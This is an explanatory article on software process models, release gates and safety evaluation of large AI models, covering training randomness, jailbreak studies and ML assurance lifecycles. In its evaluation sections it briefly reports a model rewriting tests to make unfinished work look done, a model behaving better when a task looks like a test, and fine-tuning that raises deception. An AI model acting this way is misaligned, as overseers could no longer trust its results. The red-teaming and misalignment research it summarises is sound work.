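# Process and lifecycle models for safety evaluation in AI development

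## What are a process model, a safety evaluation and a release gate?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour during development, and some base decisions about further training, internal use or public release on the results. A process model describes which development activities happen, in what order, and what must be true before the next one starts. A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A gate is a decision point that work may pass only if it meets stated conditions, and a release gate is the one a finished model must pass before it reaches users. Process models and gates come from software engineering and new-product management, and are decades older than large AI models.

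Software engineers write process models because projects go wrong when people do sensible things in the wrong order. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) says a process model sets the order of the stages and the criteria for moving from one to the next, so a team knows what to do next and how long to keep doing it. Boehm calls the way to do the work inside a stage, such as drawing up a design, a method. The earliest programmers had neither a process model nor a method. They wrote some code and then fixed it, and after enough fixes the code became so tangled that every further fix was expensive. Lecture notes from Central Connecticut State University add that a process description may also name the people responsible for each activity and state what holds before it starts (its preconditions) and after it ends (its postconditions); a gate is roughly a precondition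 that somebody has the power to enforce.

### Four process models

In 1970 Winston Royce, who had spent nine years mostly on spacecraft software, drew the sequence that engineers now call the waterfall: requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing, operations. In its plain form each stage ends before the next begins. Royce, in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, thought the concept sound but wrote that the plain version "is risky and invites failure". His reason was specific. Testing comes near the end, and it is the first occasion on which anyone observes the program's timing, storage and data transfer instead of estimating them on paper. If those miss their limits, a patch seldom helps. The team has to change the design or even the requirements, and Royce put the possible overrun at 100 percent of schedule or cost. He proposed five remedies:

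- sketch the program design before the detailed analysis;
- document everything;
- build the program twice, so that a 30-month project might spend ten months on a pilot version;
- plan the testing, and give much of it to specialists who did not write the code;
- commit the customer formally at several points before delivery.

*Iterative and Incremental Development* (C++ Report, 1999) speculates that managers took one or two of Royce's illustrations and ignored his words. By 1988, according to Boehm, the waterfall was the basis of most government and industry standards for acquiring software. Boehm thought it worked well for compilers and secure operating systems, which engineers can fully specify in advance. For interactive programs, it led teams to write detailed specifications for interfaces that nobody yet understood, and then large quantities of unusable code.

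The V-model keeps the same sequence but arranges it in two arms. *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2025), an entry in SEBoK, an online systems engineering reference, takes its definition from Forsberg and Mooz, who in 1991 placed the user's needs at the upper left and a system validated by the user at the upper right. Specifications run down the left arm to the code, and tests run up the right. In *The V-model of software development*, Sommerville (2008) states that every stage of the software process has a related testing activity. In the version in *New Models for Test Development* (2000), unit tests check the smallest pieces of code against the detailed design, integration tests check the joined pieces against the architecture, system tests check the whole against the specification, and acceptance tests check it against the original requirements. Engineers can design each test while they write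 the matching specification, long before there is any code to run. The left arm also includes reviews. In *Vee Life Cycle Model*, Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues describe a requirements review before detailed design starts and a critical design review before the team releases its designs for building.

Sommerville associates the V-model with tightly controlled work such as safety-critical systems, and RoboticLab's *Typical Software Lifecycle Models* describes it as a natural fit for the standards for car electronics and aircraft software. The model depends on well-stated requirements at the outset. Tests on the right arm can only catch departures from the specifications on the left arm, so no test covers a hazard that nobody wrote down.

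Boehm's spiral model replaces the fixed sequence with repeated cycles. The team starts each cycle by identifying the objectives for part of the product, the alternative ways of achieving them, and the constraints. It then compares the alternatives, identifies the uncertainties that most threaten the project, and works to reduce them with a prototype, simulation, benchmark or user survey. The largest remaining risk determines the next step. The team builds another prototype if that risk is getting the user interface wrong, but may proceed much as in a waterfall if it is going over budget. Each cycle ends with a review, where the people concerned commit to the next cycle or end the project.

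Boehm's example of the spiral model is a set of programming tools that his employer, the contractor TRW, built for its engineers. The first round took two person-months and ruled out a single shared computer, and with it a whole class of solutions, because TRW's classified projects needed separate levels of security. The second took twelve person-months and set a spending limit of $10,000 a person. Boehm reports that every project that fully adopted the tools raised its productivity by at least half, although the baseline was a cost model's prediction and he was judging his own system. He also reports that the team underestimated how many projects would refuse a Unix-based host computer, which illustrates the model's weak point: it depends on people who can recognise the big risks. An inexperienced team may elaborate the parts it understands, neglect the rest, and appear to make progress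 while the project heads for disaster.

Agile development shortens the cycle to weeks. Bergmann and Smolnik's *Structuring and managing the new product development process* paraphrases the four values of its founding document, the Agile Manifesto of 2001: people and their interactions matter more than processes and tools, working software more than comprehensive documentation, collaboration with customers more than contract negotiation, and adaptation more than a rigid plan. Teams work in sprints, typically of one to four weeks, and try to end each with something a customer can test. Continuous delivery automates the remaining steps needed to get the software to users. When a programmer submits a change, a server rebuilds the program and runs stored tests. Many of these are regression tests, which repeat earlier checks to see whether the program still behaves as it should. If a test fails,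 the change goes no further.

This removes the separate testing phase that worried Royce, but it only works where tests are quick and use few enough resources to run many times a day. The CCSU notes warn that managers lose sight of progress when nobody documents each version, and that a program's structure decays as increments are added unless someone pays to clean it up. RoboticLab considers agile methods less suitable for safety certification unless a team combines them with something like the V-model. According to CCSU, most large systems combine elements of several process models.

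### Where the gate comes from

The most explicit account of what happens at the boundary between two stages comes from outside software. Robert Cooper, a business professor at McMaster University in Canada, compared firms that succeeded in bringing new products to market with firms that failed, and in the late 1980s used the differences to design a system of stages and gates. *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented it as a new tool for managers. The current version begins with a search for ideas, followed by five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. A gate precedes each stage.

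In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper explains that every gate has the same three components: deliverables, criteria and an output. The project team brings the deliverables, such as test results and financial analyses, which management has specified in advance. Senior managers then judge the project against the criteria. Bergmann and Smolnik divide these into "must meet" and "should meet", and Cooper's later version separates the project's readiness from its value to the business. The output is one of four decisions: go, kill, hold (pause the project) or recycle (send it back to redo the work). A "go" also settles the budget, the staff and the date of the next gate. Cooper calls the managers who decide gatekeepers. They control the resources that the next stage needs, so their refusal takes effect immediately.

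A firm spends little in the early stages, when much is unknown, and more in later ones, when it knows more. It is harder to establish how much the system improves results. Cooper cites surveys in which 88% of American firms that develop new products, and about 54% of firms worldwide, use it or something similar, and he reports development times that are often 30% shorter. However, his company sells services built on the system, and wide use does not prove that it improves results. Bergmann and Smolnik are also favourable, but they record complaints of bureaucracy and long development times, which led firms to put agile sprints inside the stages while keeping the gates. A company can therefore use gates without following a waterfall model, for example by placing one at the end of a spiral cycle or after a dozen sprints.

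AI developers can borrow the form of Cooper's gate more easily than its criteria. His gates keep a firm from spending money on a product that will not sell, whereas a safety gate has to protect people outside the firm from a product that may sell very well. Managers who hold back such a product give up revenue instead of saving money.

### How a developer makes a large AI model

A large language model begins as a network of billions of numbers, called weights, with random starting values. In pretraining, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. This can take months on thousands of specialised chips. The data, code and settings make up the training recipe, and one execution of the recipe is a training run. A number called the seed determines the random choices made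 during a run, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can produce models that behave differently.

During training, the program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights. Engineers need checkpoints to recover from hardware failures, but each one is also a working model that evaluators can test. Royce's spacecraft programmers had nothing comparable to test unless they built a pilot version. A test result applies only to the checkpoint that produced it, and another month of training may add new abilities.

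A pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring method rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Teams repeat post-training many times with different data, so it resembles the short cycles of spiral or agile development. Pretraining is closer to a single waterfall stage because it takes a long time and is expensive to repeat.

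The first users of a model are often the developer's own staff. Using the model for real work inside the company, called internal deployment, may begin well before the public hears of the model and can give it access to the company's code and computers. The developer then releases the model, either through an app or programming interface that the developer controls or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Developers usually add further safeguards to a hosted model, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers) and account monitoring. After release, a developer may swap in a new checkpoint, connect a new tool, rewrite the standing instructions or adjust a classifier, and any of these can change what users are able to do with the system.

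### Three kinds of safety evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to succeed. To test hacking ability, for example, evaluators can build a closed network of computers with a known weakness, hide a string of characters on one machine, give the model a command line, and record whether it retrieves the string. They try to get the model's best performance, because a poor score is reassuring only if they made a serious effort to raise it. They therefore supply tools, allow repeated attempts, and may use a version without the training to refuse, since a refusal doesn't show how skilled the model is.

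An evaluation of behavioural tendency measures what a model does when it has a choice. For example, evaluators might assign a programming task whose tests no honest solution can pass, and leave the test files editable. Over several hundred runs, they count how often the model reports the problem and how often it rewrites the tests to make its work look finished. The resulting rates depend on the situation as much as on the model, so a small change in the instructions may change them. A model may also behave better when the task looks like a test, which would make the measured rate of rewriting too low.

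Safeguard tests cover the whole system that users interact with, including its classifiers and account controls. In a typical test, skilled attackers have a fixed number of hours to get usable answers to a list of forbidden requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, by disguising the questions or splitting them up. Evaluators record how many requests succeeded and how much effort each took. Changing a filter can change the results even if the model's weights stay the same.

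These measurements cover different dangers, and a good result on one does not make up for a missing result on another. Strong safeguards may justify releasing a model with dangerous skills through a controlled interface, but they offer little protection once the weights are public. Inside the company, where staff may use the model with fewer filters, more of the risk comes from the model's own tendencies.

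At a release gate, the evaluation results serve as Cooper's deliverables. The criteria come from a frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy linking evaluation results to safeguards and to decisions on development or release. Such a policy typically names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The possible outputs match Cooper's: release the model, abandon it, hold it until better safeguards are ready, or train it further and test it again. Developers set triggers separately from the gate. A trigger is an event that makes an evaluation due, such as a rise in training compute or the passage of a certain number of months.

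How early the people at the release gate can learn of problems depends on where the process puts its tests. *Testing in the Lifecycle* (Anderson, 2011) points out that software lifecycles distribute testing differently, which can affect where engineers discover faults. In their original form, the four process models place testing as follows.

| Process model | When the team designs its tests | When the tests run | What a failure leads to |
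|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall, plain form | Before or during the testing stage | Once, after coding and before operations | Redesign, or new requirements, late in the project |
| V-model | Alongside each matching specification | After coding, from the smallest unit up to the whole system | A return to the specification that the test checks |
| Spiral | In each cycle, for the risks that matter most | In every cycle, on prototypes and simulations as well as finished code | A different next cycle, or the end of the project |
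| Agile with continuous delivery | Together with each small piece of work | Automatically, at every change | The change waits until someone fixes it |

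## Why does the randomness of training strain software process models?

The waterfall, the V-model, the spiral and agile development put their tests at different points, but they make much the same assumptions about the thing under test:

- engineers can write down its requirements and divide them among its parts;
- a change to one part has effects that stay nearby;
- the same source gives the same product every time;
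- a test that the product has passed stays passed until somebody changes something.

Agile teams rely least on written requirements and most on repeated tests. Trained models routinely break all four assumptions, whereas ordinary programs break them occasionally, and programmers treat each violation as a bug.

### Requirements and parts

In the V-model, each test checks a written specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how this pairing is affected when a car's software contains a trained component. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, follows the V-model. It assumes that engineers specify each component fully and check each design step against the one before it, so that an assessor can trace the finished behaviour back to the hazards it should prevent. A trained component has a set of examples instead of a detailed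 specification, and no set of examples is complete.

Writing specifications more carefully would not always close the gap. Salay and colleagues give the example of recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can specify some properties, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out some errors, but people partly learn such categories from examples and cannot reduce them to rules. Harmful assistance is at least as hard to define. A developer can write that a model must not help anyone make a nerve agent, but no rule separates that help from a chemistry lesson in every case. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) lists missing requirements specifications and missing design specifications first among the characteristics of machine learning models.

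Dividing the requirements among parts is no easier. Salay and colleagues discuss a network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, with no separate lane detector for one team to specify and test. Researchers may find regions in such a network that seem to do distinct jobs, but those regions emerge during training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Large language models are similar, in that nobody builds a model's ability to refuse as a separate module with its own unit tests.

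### Changes with distant effects

In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google named another difficulty "changing anything changes everything". If engineers alter one of a model's input signals and retrain it, the training program also adjusts the importance of the others. Changes to the training settings or the choice of data have similarly wide effects. SEBoK's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* lists this entanglement among the validation problems of AI systems. In conventional software, programmers contain the effects of a change by putting interfaces between modules, but a neural network's answers depend on shared weights.

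Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured one such effect. They fine-tuned two small open models, meaning that they trained the finished models further, using general questions and answers from versions of datasets that omit anything related to safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original, although nobody had set out to change how it refused. When they fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, it fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on human answers, so the new content in the human answers seems to cause most of the increase.

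Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues describe the experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) that introduced the term, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the same pattern in three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts from outside those domains, with eight answers each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

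A regression test that covers only the feature engineers meant to change would miss all of this, and a single overall score may miss some of it too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Deception rose especially consistently across the models, but models with similar overall rates of misalignment differed in which behaviours had changed, and a low overall rate could hide a large shift in one behaviour. Sculley's phrase is a warning, not a measurement. Many behaviours may barely change in a given update, but process models are strained because engineers cannot tell from the update alone which behaviours will shift.

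### Sources of randomness

A compiler translates source code into a working program by fixed rules. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that, under the aviation standard DO-178C, evidence about source code does not count for the finished program unless the compilation is also certified. Some avionics engineers use CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof that the program it produces matches the source.

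Training has no equivalent proof, and random events enter it in several places:

- **Initial weights.** These are random numbers.
- **Data order.** The program shuffles the data. Each batch moves the weights on from wherever the previous batch left them, so a different order leads somewhere else.
- **Parallel arithmetic.** Computers round as they add. Add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and subtract 10²⁰, and the computer gives 0. Do the subtraction first and it gives 0.1. Some training operations let many processor cores add to one total in whatever order they finish.
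- **Sampling in reinforcement learning.** The model's attempts at a task are random draws, and the attempts that happen to score well determine what it learns next.

A seed fixes the initial weights and the data order. It does not fix the order in which processor cores finish.

Randomness at the time of use is a separate matter, because it arises after the weights have stopped changing. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and a program then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely fragments. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Hosted models often give different answers anyway, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the server's workload is the cause. A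 server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its sums, which affects the rounding. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely fragments is chosen, after which the texts diverge. Many engineers blamed cores finishing in random order, but the calculation that produces an answer contains no operation that depends on that order, although a common way of calculating the corrections during training does.

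Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to complete one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. After its engineers rewrote three operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 were identical, though the model ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for serving models. The fix also matters for reinforcement learning, where one program generates the attempts and another updates the weights. If the two round differently, the model learns from attempts generated with slightly different probabilities than its current version would assign. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte report that training became unstable without a correction for this mismatch, and stable once the two calculations matched.

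Safety test results can vary because of randomness when a model is run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on several models under five sampling seeds. At temperature 0, the models refused on some attempts and complied on others for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. The automatic grader caused some of these flips, including at least 9 of one model's 81 at temperature 0. A model can therefore pass a test once and fail it the next time with the same weights. Evaluators can measure this variation by repeating the prompts, but that won't show them what a different training run would have produced.

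### What happens when researchers train the same model again

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind as the training data but set aside for testing. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

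Software designed for clinics behaved similarly. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. These systems are small by current standards, and none was a chatbot. The experiment still shows how randomness leads to trouble later. The developers could not distinguish the copies using their test, so chance decided which one they got.

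It was harder to check whether language models behave like this, because repeating a pretraining run is expensive. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did so in *PolyPythias* for five sizes of a small open model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were much less so. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in training error and lower final scores. Statistics on the weights predicted the poor results reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when most of the money had been spent. The models had no safety training, so the study could not test whether refusals vary in the same way.

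Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether models trained the same way fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal training. They used a public collection of one-billion-weight models, with three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety post-training under two random seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreaks 20 times each. For every pair of models, they compared how often the two failed to refuse each prompt, and corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers.

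| What the two models share | Correlation of their failures, prompt by prompt | Chance that a prompt which breaks one at least 9 times in 10 does the same to the other | How often one attack's lead of 10 to 20 points over another reverses on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run; only the post-training seed differs | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
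| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating the pretraining run had almost as large an effect on which jailbreaks worked as changing the data did. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of model pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when pretraining was repeated on the same data.

Fixing the seed hardly helped. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. Models built on the original and the repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for separate seeds than to that for a shared run. Models built on the two repeats, which ran on the same hardware and software, correlated with each other at only 0.851. Small differences in arithmetic apparently accumulated over the whole pretraining run and produced a model with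 different weak points.

A red team that has studied one training run has a rough idea of how vulnerable another will be on average, but a poor idea of which attack to guard against first. The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often a model broke, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though these shares are highly uncertain. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model broke another run on the same data only about 7% less often. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, which inflated the average failure rate from an estimated 28% to 53%. The difference between shared and separate runs remained when Chang and colleagues checked four models against human labels.

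Smaller studies find variation in refusal rates after fine-tuning alone. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tune under five seeds. In the most extreme case, changing the seed raised the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled from 73% to 82%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds of three refusal-training recipes on a model with eight billion weights. The largest differences between seeds were 2.3 percentage points in unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8 points in needless refusals on one test of harmless requests. Two seeds can show that results vary but give little idea of how much. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports a larger gap of 20 points in refusal rate between two runs of one configuration, but the test had ten prompts, so the gap amounts to two answers and could easily be due to sampling.

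The evidence on deception and misalignment is thinner. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers 104 combinations of model and dataset but doesn't repeat them across seeds because of the computing required. Some of the differences it reports between models may therefore come from chance in a single run. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of a better outcome, but no strong run learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This hints that emergent misalignment comes more from the training recipe than from an unlucky run, though changing the schedule is a different test from changing the seed.

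No developer appears to have published safety results from repeated training runs of a frontier model. The largest repeated pretraining that Chang and colleagues mention is ten runs of a model with seven billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips, and a frontier run takes far more. In their own comparison, the effect was present at 150 million, 300 million and one billion weights and somewhat weaker at the largest size, which is too little evidence to extrapolate to larger models. Repeating only post-training would take less compute, and the figure of 0.984 suggests developers would find little variation. But that figure may understate the variation, because Chang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and their post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. Frontier post-training uses a great deal of reinforcement learning, which adds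 its own randomness.

### Does machine learning break the V-model?

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, holds that the randomness of training strains software process models. The argument concerns the left arm of the V model. A trained model has data in place of detailed requirements and weights in place of a design, and no reviewer can trace a requirement from one to the other. The tests on the right arm therefore lack the specifications they were meant to check. Inspecting the data instead only shifts the difficulty to the data. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that engineers must map the data to the requirements before they can trace a weight to a requirement. Koopman and Wagner wrote in 2016 that how to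 validate training data was an open question, in a passage quoted in EEJournal's *When Lives Depend on Your Machine-Learned Model*.

A natural response to the randomness of training is to evaluate the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed once training stops. Evaluators can test it as they would test a program whose supplier keeps the source code secret. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* takes this approach and calls for developers to demonstrate that the learned model satisfies its safety requirements, either by testing it on data kept apart from the training data or by analysing the model itself. Urban and Miné found that most formal verification methods for machine learning also examine the trained network rather than the training process.

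Many established software safety techniques still apply to machine learning. Salay and colleagues went through the 34 that ISO 26262 prescribes for individual software units. Tests that treat a component as a closed box, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, work unchanged. A code walk-through needs adapting, and a ban on reusing variable names has no meaning for a network. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning models, so most do, at least with some adaptation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes what each phase of the V-model would involve for a trained component. Other researchers revise the V-model itself, as the next section describes.

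This reply answers much of the worry about randomness, because testing a checkpoint tests what users will get, however random its training was, provided that evaluators run the test often enough and under conditions similar to those of use. But it does not restore the left arm of the V-model. York's objective assumes that safety requirements have been defined, so hazards that nobody wrote down still go untested. Shaw points out that ordinary software has this weakness too, because much of what clients expect is tacit and never reaches the written requirements. But a reviewer reading ordinary code may come across a function that nobody asked for, and has no comparable chance of finding one in a language model's weights. Koopman's claim is therefore strongest where the V-model depends on tracing and review, and weak as an objection to testing finished weights.

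### Certifying weights and certifying a recipe

A developer who certifies a model's weights is making a claim about one file, which needs tests of that file. Certifying a training recipe is a claim about all the models the recipe is likely to produce, so the developer needs several runs or an argument for why another run would not turn out worse. *Formal and Practical Elements* draws a related distinction between a trained model's robustness to disturbances in its input and a learning algorithm's robustness to changes in its training data.

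Avionics engineers can carry evidence from source code to the finished program because a certified compiler connects the two. AI developers have no such connection between a training recipe and its weights, so a good result for one set of weights does not automatically hold for the next. Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that training can produce solutions with very different internal structures even when they behave alike, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

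Earlier results still have some value after retraining. Chang and colleagues' evidence suggests that they are a good guide if a developer repeats the same post-training on the same pretrained model and changes only the order of the examples. They are a much weaker guide to a new pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues suggest may need its own red-teaming. If the developer has also changed the fine-tuning data, the work on emergent misalignment gives reason to expect surprises in areas that the new data never mentioned. Royce's remedy of building a pilot version first is also less useful here than it was for spacecraft software, because a small pilot model provides evidence about the training recipe, but its weak points may differ from those of the full-sized model.

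Randomness may still be a smaller problem than underspecification. If engineers made training perfectly reproducible, so that one recipe always gave the same weights, regression testing would become easier and experiments that vary the seed would show no differences. But the recipe would be as underspecified as before. It would produce one of the many models that could have passed the developer's tests, with no reason to think it was the one the developer wanted, and the developer could no longer see the alternatives. If the tests covered every behaviour that mattered, variation between runs would cost money but do little harm, because any model that passed would be acceptable.

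Some faults do not vary between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong behaviour. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already believed to be cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so networks from further training runs would probably have relied on it too. To find the fault, somebody had to think of testing the network on skin without ink.

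## Which process models have been proposed for machine learning?

Process models for machine learning add stages for gathering data, allow many rounds of training, and usually continue after release. Most describe how to build a model that works. A few also describe how to show that it is safe, mainly for narrow components such as software that spots pedestrians.

Nearly all the proposed process models let teams return to earlier stages, because model development is hard to plan. *Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models*, a textbook chapter, reports an experiment in which each participant spent four hours building a model to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy improved in uneven steps, often after long stretches without progress, and the final models differed substantially. The chapter concludes that a team can hardly know in advance how long the work will take or how accurate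 the model will become.

### Workflows for building a working model

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, describe a workflow in common use at Microsoft. A product idea goes in, and a model running inside a product comes out. There are nine stages:

1. **Model requirements.** Designers decide which features machine learning can provide and what type of model suits them.
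2. **Data collection.** The team finds existing datasets or gathers its own.
3. **Data cleaning.** It removes inaccurate and noisy records.
4. **Data labelling.** Engineers, experts or paid crowd workers attach the right answer to each record.
5. **Feature engineering.** The team selects the information that the model will use. Neural networks often do this for themselves during training.
6. **Training.**
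7. **Evaluation.** Engineers test the model against metrics they chose beforehand. In critical domains, people may also examine its output at length.
8. **Deployment.**
9. **Monitoring.** The team watches for errors in real use.

The team may return to any earlier stage if evaluation or monitoring gives poor results. For instance, if the data in real use differ from the training data, engineers may collect more representative examples and run the whole workflow again. Microsoft's teams fitted these loops into their existing agile processes.

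None of the nine stages is a safety check. Microsoft had asked all its teams to follow principles on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, but Amershi and colleagues do not cover the details. A team could test for harmful behaviour during evaluation, but only if someone had chosen a metric for it.

CRISP-ML(Q) gives more detail about what a team should check. It extends CRISP-DM, a process model from 2000 for data mining (searching existing data for useful patterns). Studer, Bui and colleagues, most of whom worked at Mercedes-Benz or the Technical University of Berlin, proposed it in 2020. Their paper, *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, objects that CRISP-DM ends at deployment and gives little guidance on quality. The six phases of CRISP-ML(Q) are business and data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. In each phase, the team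 states a task's requirements, identifies what could go wrong, and applies methods to reduce any risk it cannot accept.

Studer and colleagues illustrate the first phase with a factory where manual quality checks have a failure rate of 3%. The business wants a lower rate, so the data scientists set a minimum accuracy of 97%, and managers add a financial measure such as the saving per part. If there are too few examples to train on, the team should pause or end the project at this point.

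During modelling, engineers train with several random seeds and report the average and spread of the results. Studer and colleagues call reporting only the best result a "common but dubious practice". Process models rarely address this variation between training runs directly. For the final evaluation, the team uses a test set held back from development, preferably one collected by different people. Experts in machine learning and in the subject then compare the results with the success criteria and decide whether to deploy. If the model falls short, the team returns to modelling or data preparation, or stops.

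Testing continues after release. A model may need an update if its inputs change greatly, anomalies become too frequent or performance drops, and every updated model needs a new evaluation before deployment. The team should also be able to return to an earlier model if an update goes wrong. Developers of general-purpose models could adopt these rules with little change, but Studer and colleagues state that they did not design the process for safety-critical systems. Its success criteria come from the business, and a model can meet all of them while harming people the business never considered.

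ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard from 2023, is broader and less specific. It adapts existing system and software lifecycle standards, and adds processes for acquiring knowledge, engineering data and continuously validating an AI system. Each organisation chooses its own order of work and criteria. The standard therefore gives managers a common vocabulary and a list of things to cover, but doesn't specify which step a team should go to after a system fails a safety test.

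### Building a safety argument alongside the model

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, starts from what could go wrong in the larger system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed it at the University of York. The team begins with the safety requirements of the whole system, such as a car, and with descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component that will use machine learning. It finishes with a safety case for that component. The work has six stages:

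1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must help to meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate those into requirements that developers can test on a model.
3. **Data management.** They define what the data must contain, then gather and check the data.
4. **Model learning.** Developers create the model and test it.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the model against its safety requirements.
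6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the system and test the two together.

Each stage ends by producing part of the safety argument, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasoning just before release. The argument has to include assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties as well as favourable results.

Hawkins and colleagues use a self-driving car to show how to translate system requirements into requirements for a model. The car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when it is 50 metres away. For the neural network, which draws boxes around objects, this becomes a more exact requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Testers can measure this easily, but someone must still show that boxes this accurate are good enough for the car to stop in time. AMLAS therefore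 includes a separate activity to check the model's requirements against the system's.

A failure in verification can send the team back to training, to the data or to the requirements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a later version of the lifecycle with stricter checkpoints. Before deployment, testers independent of the developers must verify the model on data that the developers did not have during training. The safety case must also be approved. After release, monitors check for conditions the system was not built to handle, and violations of the safety requirements can invalidate the safety case.

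The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, bends the V-model into a W. Engineers go down the first stroke from requirements to data and training, and up the second to check the trained model. They then go down again, to convert the model into a version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and up a final time to test the converted model and the system around it. The extra strokes are there because conversion can change a model's behaviour, for example by rounding its weights. If the trained model fails, the likely causes are the data, the training or the requirements. If only the converted model fails, engineers can look first at the conversion. (Studer and colleagues cite a different W-model, from a 2017 article on deep learning in cars.)

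*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning at Level 1, where the software assists a human. The guidance is not legally binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

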